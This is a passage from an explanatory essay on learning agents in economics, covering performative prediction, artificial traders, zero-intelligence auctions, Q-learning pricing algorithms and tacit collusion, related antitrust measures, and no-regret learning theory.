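Whether retraining finds a stable model depends on how strongly the predictions affect the data. Perdomo and colleagues define *ε* as the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. Training minimises a measure of error called the loss. *γ* is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and *β* (not the belief *β* above) is an upper limit on how quickly its slope changes. If *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round reduces the distance to it by at least a fixed proportion. They also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any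 one of these assumptions does not hold.

For a single forecast with squared error as the loss, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so *ε* must be less than 1. In the onion market, it is 1.5. A developer who retrained a forecasting program each year on that year's price alone would in effect be repeating the last price, and would get the same growing swings. *ε* measures the size of a forecast's effect on the price but not its direction, so it is also 1.5 in the resale market, where a higher forecast raises the price. Training on all the past data would fix the program in the onion market but not in the resale market.

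Some situations have no stable forecast. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the chance of a jam on a road. If the forecast is 50% or more, drivers avoid the road and there is no jam. If the forecast is lower, they crowd onto the road and cause one. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure, in which the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever as it is retrained.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the requirement that predictions have only a weak effect. It instead requires the learning rule to have low regret, meaning that in hindsight the learner could not have done much better with any one fixed forecast. Averaging past prices qualifies as long as prices stay within bounds. A guarantee this general has to allow for a mixture of forecasts, such as an app that varies its forecast from day to day, because the road example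 has no single stable forecast.

A stable forecast does not always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 70% makes the true chance 74%, a forecast of 74% makes it 74.8%, and retraining ends at 75%, where the forecast is correct. A forecast of 83% would be wrong, since the coin would land heads only 77% of the time. But its average squared error would be 0.183, lower than the correct forecast's 0.188, because the higher forecast makes heads more likely and the coin therefore more predictable.

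An onion farmer has no reason to exaggerate a forecast, because one farmer's forecast does not move the price, but a company whose forecasts reach most of a market could have one. Rational expectations therefore correspond to the stable model, which is not necessarily the model a powerful forecaster would choose. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models are close when predictions affect outcomes only a little.

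Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review *Performative Prediction* (2023) interprets retraining in general as a process that moves towards an equilibrium. Its examples include a generative model trained partly on the output of earlier versions. Repeated training converges if that output makes up a small enough share of the training data.

### Which good becomes money?

The onion farmers have only one number to learn, and the economist has told them which one. Around 1990, economists began to give artificial agents more open-ended tasks. Mercado's *Artificial Economics* defines an artificial agent as an entity that processes information by applying a set of rules in sequence. It may be very simple or quite sophisticated.

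In 1990, Ramon Marimon, Ellen McGrattan and Thomas Sargent tested whether agents who learn from experience would invent money. They used a model by Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright with three goods, which we can call salt, cloth and cattle. Salt is the cheapest to store and cattle the most expensive. Cloth makers want salt, salt makers want cattle, and cattle breeders want cloth, so no two traders want each other's products. Each trader can store one unit of one good and meets one other trader at random each period.

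One solution is for salt to serve as money. Cattle breeders accept it although they have no use for it, because they can later exchange it for cloth. If the traders value consumption highly enough compared with the cost of storage, patient and rational cloth makers should also accept cattle. Cattle are expensive to keep, but salt makers are always willing to give salt for them. Kiyotaki and Wright called the outcome in which only salt serves as money the fundamental equilibrium, and the one in which cloth makers also accept cattle the speculative equilibrium.

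Marimon and colleagues gave each type of trader a list of 72 trading rules and 12 consumption rules. A trading rule might be "if I hold cloth and my partner holds salt, offer to trade". Each rule had a score, roughly the average reward that had followed its use, and traders followed the highest-scoring rule that applied. Part of each rule's score passed to the rule used just before it, so the reward for consuming salt gradually raised the score of the trade that had obtained it. The traders knew neither their own preferences nor the storage costs until they experienced them.

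With 50 traders of each type and a value of 100 for consumption, salt became money. After 1,000 periods, cattle breeders held salt 50.6% of the time, close to the 50% that the theory predicts. When the researchers raised the value of consumption to 500, rational cloth makers should have held cattle 29% of the time, but the artificial cloth makers hardly ever held it.

QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* rebuilds these experiments in modern code, finds the same pattern, and shows what went wrong. For every good except salt, the cloth makers' highest-scoring consumption rule was to consume it. A cloth maker who obtained cattle would have consumed them at once, for no benefit, so it could never have discovered that salt makers would accept them in trade. By the time the scores had settled, no agents were speculating. Marimon and colleagues thought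 that their agents experimented too little.

QuantEcon's *1993 Prospects for Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* points out that with consumption worth 500, the speculative equilibrium is the only one that patient agents have. The artificial traders settled on simpler behaviour that was not an equilibrium. Stable behaviour is therefore weak evidence that learners have found the best response to one another, since they may only have stopped trying the alternatives.

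Another experiment added a worthless token that nobody could consume and that cost nothing to store. Traders learned to accept it because others did. In QuantEcon's version, each type of trader held the token between 22% and 37% of the time after 1,250 periods. These traders had started with random rules, and a procedure modelled on evolution bred new rules from the successful ones. The method is not reliable, and QuantEcon warns that some runs with random starting rules end with little trade.

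The results also depend on the details of the program. In a version of the economy where different groups make the goods, the original traders speculated for about 500 periods before stopping, while those in QuantEcon's reconstruction stopped within 50. Sargent wrote of "a concomitant sensitivity of outcomes to details of adaptive algorithms". Researchers had designed the scoring system by hand, with the equilibrium in mind, so its successes are less impressive than a general-purpose learner's would be.

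The last of the 1990 experiments had five goods, and the researchers ran the program to find a candidate equilibrium because they did not know what the equilibrium was. Holland and Miller (1991) made the general case for this method rather than reporting a single decisive experiment. They argued that economists had largely avoided the question of how people choose when they keep facing new situations, because their mathematical tools were poorly suited to it, and proposed studying adaptive programs in artificial worlds instead. Bookstaber, in *Economics for Humans*, a later introduction to their paper, describes the approach as based on simulations rather than mathematical solutions. However, a simulation shows only what happened with particular settings, and different settings may give a different answer.

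### How fast should traders learn?

Holland also created the Santa Fe artificial stock market with Brian Arthur, Blake LeBaron, Richard Palmer and Paul Tayler. In their 1997 study, 25 artificial traders divided their money between a safe asset and a stock that paid a fluctuating dividend. Each trader had 100 forecasting rules. Some rules applied when the price was high or low compared with the dividend, and others when the price had recently been rising. Traders used the rules that had been most accurate, and an evolutionary procedure occasionally replaced the worst ones.

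When traders revised their rules only about once every 1,000 periods, the price stayed close to the rational expectations price and there was little trading. When they revised them about once every 250 periods, bubbles and crashes appeared, trading rose, and many traders used rules based on past price movements. The dividend process and the traders' goals were the same in both cases.

When all traders revise their rules slowly, the market changes little, and each trader sees a long record of how each rule performs in it. A rule based on the dividend does well in such a market. If everyone revises often, a rule that detects a rising price may be accurate for a while simply because other traders have adopted similar rules and are buying. The larger steps cause trouble for much the same reason as in the onion market, where each forecast moved the price that the next forecast had to match.

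Norman Ehrentreich later re-examined the program and found that its evolutionary procedure was biased towards rules with more conditions. After the correction, the use of past price movements no longer spread in the same way. This makes the well-known result about speed less secure, at least as an explanation of why real traders study price charts.

Learning can also produce trade where rational agents would not trade. If everyone in a market is rational and trades only to profit from information, an offer to sell is a sign that the seller knows something bad, so nobody should accept it. In one example in QuantEcon's edition of Sargent's chapter, traders who are still learning what prices reveal do trade with each other, but the trading gradually stops as they learn, so they end up where rational agents would.

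Learning is most likely to reproduce the rational outcome when mistaken beliefs move the market in a way that corrects those beliefs, the learners adjust gradually, and they try actions that they don't yet know are profitable. An economist can check the first condition by hand, as Bray did. The other two depend on the learning program, so an economist who knows only what the agents want and what they can do cannot check them. The onion market is also an easier case than a market with two learning sellers, because each farmer is too small to affect the others alone.

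### What the rules of a market can do

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a laboratory market with programs that made random bids and offers and, unlike the agents in the studies above, learned nothing. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can both name prices at any time and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. The only restriction was that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost. With that restriction, the traders captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

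A small market shows how this can happen. Three buyers value a sack of onions at $10, $8 and $3, and three sellers have costs of $2, $4 and $9. The total gain is largest, at $12, if the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. The third buyer could lower that total by buying from the first seller. But that buyer can never bid more than $3, while the first buyer, choosing at random between $0 and $10, bids more than $3 seven times out of ten. The buyers who gain most from trade therefore tend to win, even though they all bid at random.

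Without the restriction, the buyer who values onions at $3 might pay $10 to the seller whose cost is $9, and the total gain would fall by $6. Gode and Sunder counted the restriction as part of the market's discipline and concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes mostly from its structure, regardless of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. Refusing to trade at a loss is arguably a form of rationality, but a very small one, and a computerised market could enforce it for traders who lacked it.

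Efficiency in this sense measures only the total gain. If the first buyer trades with the first seller, the total gain is $8 whether the price is $3 or $9, but the buyer gets $7 of it at a price of $3 and $1 at a price of $9. Results from random traders therefore can't be used to predict how people and programs would divide the gains if they traded in the same market.

Rajarshi Das, James Hanson, Jeffrey Kephart and Gerald Tesauro of IBM tested this in 2001 by letting people and bidding programs trade with each other in a double auction. Some programs were developed from Gode and Sunder's random traders, with a simple rule for adjusting their profit margin. Others used past bids to estimate how likely a new bid was to succeed. The programs consistently gained more than the people. Prices stayed away from the equilibrium for long periods, although they had converged to it in earlier experiments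 with only people or only programs.

The double auction is also an easy case, because each buyer knows what the good is worth. In the *Diagon* experiment (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 language model agents posted tasks such as data analysis and document editing, bid for each other's tasks and carried them out. The agent that had posted a task owed at least half the agreed price, and decided whether to pay the rest after inspecting the work. It could not see the work's true score. Trade created value, but disputes over payment persisted. Changes to the market's rules altered the quality of the work and which agents became rich, sometimes in ways the researchers had not intended.

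Rules can thus replace much of traders' intelligence when they prevent losses and let the keenest buyers find the cheapest sellers. But rules do not show a trader what a piece of work is worth, ensure that a slower trader gets a good price from a faster one, or make sellers compete if the sellers learn that they earn more by not competing.

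## Do pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

The two shops selling the same games console ended up charging their cost of $150 because they competed only once. Most shops compete again the next day, which gives them a reason not to undercut each other. If both charge $200, a shop that undercuts its rival nearly doubles its profit that day, but it makes nothing afterwards if the rival responds by charging $150 from then on. A shop that cares enough about future profit will keep its price at $200. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the other to punish a price cut.

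These shopkeepers work out the consequences in advance. A learning program would have to discover by trial and error that high prices are profitable and that punishing a rival helps keep them high. To study whether this happens, economists have mainly used one learning rule, Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989.

### One step of Q-learning

A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. For a seller, the action is a price, and the situation might be the prices that both sellers charged in the last period. After each period, the program updates one estimate:

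new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the price the program charged, *π* is the profit it earned and *s*′ is the situation that followed. The last term is the program's highest estimate for any price in the new situation. The learning rate *α* sets the weight given to the latest experience, and the discount factor *δ* sets the weight given to future profit.

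Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95, and the program's estimate for charging 1.78 in the current situation is 6.00. It charges 1.78 and earns 0.32. In the next situation, its highest estimate for any price is 6.40. The value implied by this latest step is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.40 = 6.40, so the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.40 = 6.06. Q-learning is slow because all the other estimates stay the same.

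The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random. If it were alone in an unchanging market, it would eventually find the best prices under fairly general conditions. That guarantee does not hold when its rival is learning too.

### A market with two programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The products are similar but not identical, so the cheaper seller gets more customers without getting all of them. Seller 1's share of the potential customers is

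*q*₁ = *e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / [*e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + *e*^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Economists call this logit demand. Each unit costs 1 to make.

The competitive benchmark is a price of about 1.47, at which each seller serves 47% of potential customers and earns 0.2229 per period. The monopoly benchmark is a price of about 1.93, at which each serves 36% and earns 0.3375. The collusion index measures where average profit lies on a scale from the competitive level (0) to the monopoly level (1). If both sellers charge 1.78, for example, each earns 0.3230, and the index is (0.3230 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.87.

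The programs could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive benchmark to just above the monopoly one. They remembered only the two prices from the previous period. Those two prices could combine in 225 ways, and each program had to learn an estimate for each of its 15 possible prices under every combination, or 3,375 estimates in all. In the most closely examined version, each program began by choosing at random. It still did so half the time after about 170,000 periods, but less than 2% of the time after a million.

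The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the collusion index ended between 0.70 and 0.90. In the version they examined closely, it averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs. In 64% of those runs, both programs settled on a constant price. In the others, prices cycled, usually between two levels.

The researchers stopped a run once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. This took from about 400,000 to several million periods. The average with mid-range settings was 850,000, or about eight years if the programs change their prices every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But what a program learns with one rival doesn't transfer well to another. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about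 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

### What happens after a price cut

A high price can also be a mistake, if sellers haven't noticed that they would gain by charging less. Calvano and colleagues therefore follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who reserves the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. They point to an earlier simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs restricted their output and so raised prices. Programs with no memory restricted output even more than the others, although they couldn't punish a rival for behaviour they couldn't remember. The distinction also matters commercially, because firms would probably abandon a program that kept missing easy profits.

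To find out which explanation applied, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for one period. In one example, both sellers have been charging 1.78, and a cut to 1.62 raises a seller's profit from 0.323 to about 0.355 for that period. In the next period, the rival drops its price to about 1.54, and the program that made the cut charges about the same, although its price is no longer forced. Prices usually return to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut in this example reduces the seller's total discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and across all the runs more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

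After a small price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period before raising them again. This looks like punishment, because a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not cut prices further. The programs never learned to punish forever, which is the strategy in many textbook models. If they had, their frequent random experiments would soon have triggered an endless price war.

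The researchers also ran the programs in conditions where tacit collusion can't be profitable. Programs without memory set prices only slightly above the competitive level. When the discount factor was 0.35, so that future profit counted for little, the index fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could be due to the gaps between the available prices. The index rose a little when the researchers lowered the discount factor further, which the theory of collusion does not predict. They suspect that changing the discount factor also disrupted the programs' learning.

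The programs were close to rational in the sense used in this literature, though they had no model of each other. In about half of the 1,000 runs, each program's behaviour along the path it followed was a best response to the other's, and on average a program missed only 0.2% of the profit it could have made. The programs did less well in situations they seldom encountered.

Adding competitors weakened the effect less than one might expect. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It was 0.71 when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, and 0.70 when the programs could choose from 100 prices. The index fell most, to below 0.60, when a competitor entered and left the market at random. Punishments then became mild, and price cuts were often profitable.

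### High prices without punishment

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) reports high prices from programs that could not collude, because they had no memory of past prices and gave no weight to future profit. The programs set prices for two sellers of an identical good that costs 2 to make, and customers buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 10. A monopolist would therefore charge 10, and the competitive benchmark is about 2.1. In 100 runs, the programs settled at a median price of 8.34, and never below 5.06.

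Suppose both programs charge 8, split the customers, and earn 3 each. A program that charged 7.90 would win all the customers and earn 5.90. But it may have tried 7.90 earlier, when its rival charged less, and sold nothing. If its estimate for 7.90 has fallen below 3, it will keep charging 8, and its results at 8 will never correct that estimate. The artificial cloth makers who never learned to trade cattle had the same problem.

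Asker and colleagues then let the programs learn from the prices they had not charged. After a period in which both charged 8, a program would calculate that 7.90 would have earned it 5.90 and raise its estimate for 7.90 too. All 100 runs now reached a price of 2.13, in about 105 periods. To calculate this, a program must know its rival's price and how customers respond to prices, but much cruder knowledge also helped. When the programs knew only that a higher price never attracts more customers, they ended at prices between 2.03 and 3.84. The economists consider such knowledge realistic, since even a simple shopkeeper can infer something about sales at other prices from what sells at one price.

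The competitive result disappeared when the programs remembered the last period's prices and cared about future profit, as they did in the original experiment.

| What the program learns from | Median price if it ignores future profit | Median price if it values future profit and remembers past prices |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Every price it could have charged | 2.13 | 6.25 |

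The competitive benchmark is slightly higher in the right-hand column, at up to 2.51, because the available prices were further apart. A program can calculate what a lower price would have earned today, but not how its rival would have reacted tomorrow. Its estimate of that reaction can remain wrong, or it can be right because the rival would retaliate. With a third seller, the median fell from 6.25 to 3.34.

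Asker and colleagues also separated the two sources of high prices. When programs learned only from their own prices, and remembered past prices but ignored future profit, the median price was 8.75. So more than four fifths of the gap between the competitive price and 10 arose without the programs taking future punishment into account.

### Was it only poor exploration?

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that the two groups' programs explored differently. Their own programs tried prices at random, while those of Asker and colleagues started with estimates that were far too high and switched to another price whenever an estimate had fallen enough, which Calvano and colleagues call mechanical exploration. They maintained that programs that learn only from their own prices do learn genuinely collusive strategies when they explore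 at random.

Prices fell when Asker and colleagues added random exploration to their simplest market. With the most exploration they tried, over 10,000 periods, the median price fell to 4.15, still almost twice the competitive price. The original experiment allowed exploration to continue for far longer, and its memoryless programs came close to competitive pricing. These results suggest that enough random exploration removes most of the accidental price increase, but businesses may not accept that much exploration, since every random price risks losing sales.

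Other critics also thought the original programs had explored too little. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Abada and Lambin simulated programs that operate batteries in an electricity market. The programs quickly reached seemingly collusive decisions, but Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration could produce such results without any sophistication in the programs. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the Q-learning program works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

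If high prices come from unsophisticated learning, more sophisticated programs should set lower prices. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated programs exploit the seemingly collusive ones. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) compared ordinary Q-learning with methods that use neural networks to estimate values for many situations at once. The neural-network programs generally settled closer to the competitive price, especially when the two sellers used different methods. They also quickly outperformed Q-learning programs that had finished their training.

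That last result can be reconciled with the original finding that the trained programs earned almost all the profit available to them, because Calvano and colleagues measured each program against the one it had trained with. Profits fell sharply when the programs changed partners, which already indicated that a program could do badly against one it had not trained with.

The original team conceded part of the criticism in *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), accepting that programs sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible. They relate this "spurious" collusion to how, and how much, the programs explore. The disagreement is now mostly about whether genuine or spurious collusion is typical. The forced price cuts are good evidence that programs can learn punishment strategies by trial and error, but weaker evidence that punishment explains high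 prices in general, because simpler programs reach high prices without it.

Another objection is that real markets are noisy, so a seller can't always tell whether a rival has cut its price or demand has fallen. When demand varied at random in the 2020 experiment, the index fell only to 0.80, or to 0.70 with larger variations. But the programs could still observe each other's prices. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), by the same team, let the programs observe only a market price that also moved with random demand. Given enough time, they still learned to collude, and price wars broke out after random drops in demand as well as after a rival's deviation. The 2020 experiment did not cover lasting changes in one seller's costs that its rival can't observe. Such changes would make it harder to tell a justified price cut from one that calls for punishment.

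### Programs against people

None of these simulations shows whether programs collude more than the people they replace. Werner (2025) tested this in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* by putting both in the same market. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less. Sellers have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The competitive benchmark is 1 and the monopoly benchmark is 4.

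Werner recruited 313 participants from a German university's subject pool. They played three games, each against new opponents, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round. In markets that mixed people and programs, the program had already trained against copies of itself and no longer learned. The participants knew which sellers were programs. Another participant received the program's profits, so that cheating the program would still hurt a person.

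| Sellers in the market | Average price, two sellers | Average price, three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Only people | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One program, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two programs and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Only programs | 3.97 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the programs charged almost the monopoly price, well above what two people charged. Replacing one person with a program made no significant difference. With three sellers, replacing one person with a program made the market more competitive than one with only people, though the evidence for this is weaker. Replacing a second person raised prices again.

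People also charged more as they gained experience. Groups of three people charged 1.57 on average in their first game and 2.40 in their third, by which time they did as well as groups of three programs. Pairs of people went from 2.14 to 2.84 but never caught up with pairs of programs.

The program that Werner chose for the mixed markets charges 4 if all sellers charged 4 or all charged 1 in the last round. Otherwise it charges 1. With two sellers, each earns 120 per round when both charge 4. A person who undercuts at 3 earns 180, but the program then charges 1, and the person can earn at most 30 in the next round. Undercutting therefore earns the person at most 210 over two rounds, instead of 240. With three sellers, each earns only 80 per round when all charge 4. A person who undercuts at 3 earns 180 and then 20, which is 200 over two rounds instead of 160. This may help explain why the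 strategy worked less well in larger markets.

Many people undercut the program even when doing so was unprofitable, or failed to charge 1 when that would have restored high prices. So a program's ability to collude with other programs is a poor guide to how it will perform in a market where some sellers are human. Werner also selected the program from ten million simulated markets for each market size, looking for one that was profitable, hard to exploit and forgiving. A firm might select its program in a similar way, but the result is better evidence of what a good Q-learning program can do than of what an average one can.

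### Petrol stations and online shops

Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, but automated pricing is common. In a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, over a third of the sellers used it. Much of this software follows fixed rules, such as charging a cent less than the cheapest rival. Werner cites a survey by Giacomo Calzolari and Philip Hanspach in which 27% of third-party pricing tools were advertised as self-learning. Researchers at Alibaba reported that a pricing system using a form of Q-learning outperformed the company's earlier methods.

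The best-known field study concerns petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, who published it in 2024, could not observe which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in pricing that software would explain, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Because stations might adopt software when their profits are already changing, the researchers used adoption across each station's brand, which reflects decisions at headquarters more than conditions at one station.

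Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations adopted it. Better demand forecasting alone should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. It also resembles Werner's two-seller markets, where prices rose only once both sellers were programs.

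But the study can't show how the software raised margins, because the researchers had no access to the programs. The petrol-pricing systems that firms have described use neural networks trained on existing data, while the programs in the simulations learned from scratch. The higher margins might come from punishment, poor exploration or something simpler.

Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay propose one such explanation, based on the prices of allergy medicines at large US online retailers. Some retailers could change their prices within hours, while others did so once a week. A slow retailer knows that a fast one will soon undercut any price it sets, so it gains little by charging less. Prices can then stay above the competitive benchmark even if the software follows a fixed rule and doesn't learn. High margins after retailers adopt pricing software are therefore weak evidence of learned collusion,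 though customers pay more in either case.

### Collusion without an agreement

Cartel law forbids sellers to agree on prices. It generally doesn't forbid high prices that each seller has chosen independently, even if each expects the others to retaliate against a cut. Lawmakers and courts have tolerated this practice, called tacit collusion, partly because they considered it rare. In early laboratory experiments, people often colluded tacitly in markets with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four. Calvano and colleagues argue that their programs are cause for concern because they colluded even in markets with four sellers. However, Werner found that groups of three experienced participants colluded as successfully as groups of three programs, which complicates the comparison between programs and people.

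The programs in these experiments never communicate, and nobody tells them to collude, so an investigator would find no meeting, message or plan. Firms need not agree on which program to use either. In the simplest market that Asker and colleagues studied, a seller does at least as well with the program that learns only from its own prices, whichever program its rival uses. Both firms could therefore adopt it independently and end up with high prices.

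Unlike a sales manager, a pricing program can be copied and tested. A competition authority can obtain the program, run it in a copy of the market and force a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did. But this test only detects programs that punish price cuts, so two programs with no memory would pass it even if they charged 8.34 for something that costs 2 to make. Asker and colleagues suggest examining the design instead, because a program that uses a model of demand and estimates what other prices would have earned is more likely to compete. Abada and Lambin find that a regulator could also intervene while the programs are learning.

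It is hard to write a court order that stops a firm's algorithm from keeping prices high. A court can tell sellers to stop meeting, but an order to ignore rivals' prices would also prevent them from matching a discount.

*Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes programs that learn to collude on their own from those that help sellers collude in familiar ways. Recent American measures deal mainly with the second kind. In November 2025, the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and would let it train on such data only if they were at least a year old. New York passed a law in October 2025 against setting rents with software that combines data from several owners.

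California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. It also reduces the detail a plaintiff must provide at the start of a case. A conspiracy still requires some kind of agreement, and the rules on rents concern pooled or private data, so two shops that each train their own program on public prices would probably fall outside all three measures.

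## What do learning algorithms converge to when they compete with each other?

In the pricing simulations, the outcome depended on how the programs learned, especially on whether they also learned from prices they had not charged. Game theorists and computer scientists have looked for general results that link a property of a learning rule to the outcomes it can produce. The property they use most is regret, which is how much more a participant would have earned by acting differently.

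### Two kinds of regret

Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them nothing, to one customer a day. Each can charge $1, $2 or $3. The customer goes to the cheaper shop and picks one at random if the prices are equal, so a shop that ties earns half its price on average. For twelve days the shops happen to match each other's prices. The table shows what one of them earned, and what it would have earned at other prices if its rival's prices had stayed the same.

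| Days | Price at both shops | Earned | Always $1 | Always $2 | Always $3 | $2 whenever it charged $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | $3 | $6 | $4 | $8 | $6 | $8 |
| 5–8 | $2 | $4 | $4 | $4 | $0 | $4 |
| 9–12 | $1 | $2 | $2 | $0 | $0 | $2 |
| Total | | $12 | $10 | $12 | $6 | $14 |

External regret compares the shop's profit with that of the best single price:

external regret = max over *p* of Σ *u*(*p*, *r*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*p*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

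Here *p*ₜ is the shop's price on day *t*, *r*ₜ is its rival's price, and *u* is the shop's profit. The best single price, $2, would have earned $12. The shop earned $12, so its external regret is zero.

Swap regret allows a different replacement for each price, wherever the shop used it:

swap regret = max over *φ* of Σ *u*(*φ*(*p*ₜ), *r*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*p*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

The function *φ* replaces each price with another or leaves it unchanged. The best *φ* replaces only $3, with $2, and would have earned the shop $14, so the shop's swap regret is $2. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because replacing every price with the same one, such as $2, is also a possible choice of *φ*.

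Computer scientists call a learning rule "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the other participants do. Rules with this guarantee exist for both kinds of regret. A common one for external regret is multiplicative weights, which gives every price a weight, raises it each day according to what that price would have earned, and picks each price with probability proportional to its weight. Ordinary Q-learning has no such guarantee. In the simulations by Asker and colleagues, the programs that kept missing the gain from a small price cut had high external regret.

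Both measures hold the rival's prices fixed, so they leave out the possibility that a price cut today would have led the rival to retaliate tomorrow. Two shops that keep prices high by threatening each other therefore also have high regret.

### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose an outsider draws a pair of prices from a list that both shops know, and privately tells each shop its own price. The list is a correlated equilibrium if neither shop, after hearing its price, would gain by charging a different one while the other shop charges the price it was told. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither shop would gain by ignoring the outsider and always charging one fixed price. The second condition is weaker because the shop must decide whether to ignore the outsider before it hears its price. Every Nash equilibrium meets both conditions.

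Learning programs have no outsider to coordinate them, but a day drawn at random from their record of past prices can serve the same purpose. If both programs have low external regret, neither would have gained much by always charging one price, so the record approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium. If both have low swap regret, the record approaches a correlated equilibrium. These results describe how often each pair of prices occurs over the whole history, and the prices themselves may never converge.

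*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out what the two conditions mean when the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Suppose prices are in whole dollars, costs are zero, and the highest price either shop ever charges is $50. A shop that charges $50 sells only if its rival charges $50 too, and then earns $25 per customer on average. Charging $49 instead would earn it $49. If the rival never matches the $50, the shop earns nothing at that price and would do better at $1. So $50 cannot be the highest price in a correlated equilibrium, and the same argument rules out $49, $48 and every other price down to $3. The argument stops at $2, because cutting the price to $1 would earn $1, the same as sharing the customers at $2. Neither shop can therefore average more than $1 per customer, which is one price step.

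Low external regret does not have this effect. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with bids that also works for prices. Suppose the customer will pay up to $100, and both shops charge $100, $54, $36 or $27, each on a quarter of the days and always at the same time. Customers pay $54.25 on average, and each shop earns half of that, $27.13 a day. If one shop had always charged $99, it would have sold only on the $100 days and averaged $24.75. Always charging $53, $35 or $26 would have earned it $26.50, $26.25 or $26 a day. No single price would have earned a shop more than it already makes, so both have low external regret. Low swap regret rules out this pattern, because a shop would have earned more by charging $99 on the days it charged $100.

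Maiti and colleagues also studied other combinations of sellers with equal costs.

| Sellers in the market | Highest long-run profit |
|---|---|
| Two with low swap regret | One price step each |
| Two with only low external regret | About 37% of monopoly profit each |
| One of each | Can be a fixed share of monopoly profit each |
| Three or more, at least two of them with low swap regret | One price step each |
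| Many with only low external regret | Falls exponentially as sellers are added |

The 37% comes from calculations for several standard demand curves. A "fixed share" is one that doesn't shrink when the price steps become finer, but it may be small. With one seller of each type, the share that the proof guarantees is less than a thousandth of monopoly profit. In the calculations, profit became negligible with more than five sellers.

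### Possible outcomes and ordinary learners

Low external regret allows high prices, but ordinary learners won't necessarily reach them. Kolumbus and Nisan describe how two programs could reach any given coarse correlated equilibrium. Both follow a schedule of prices fixed in advance, and each switches to normal learning if the other departs from it. These programs meet the definition of low regret, but they look more like a cartel than like two firms learning about a market.

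Many standard learning rules, including multiplicative weights, are "mean-based", meaning that they almost never choose an action whose past record is clearly worse than another's. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that two sellers using mean-based no-regret rules end up at competitive prices. The proof gives little indication of how long this takes, because its bound on the number of rounds contains the factor *k*^(3*k*), where *k* is the number of available prices. With 20 prices, that factor is about 10^78. Actual learners may converge much faster.

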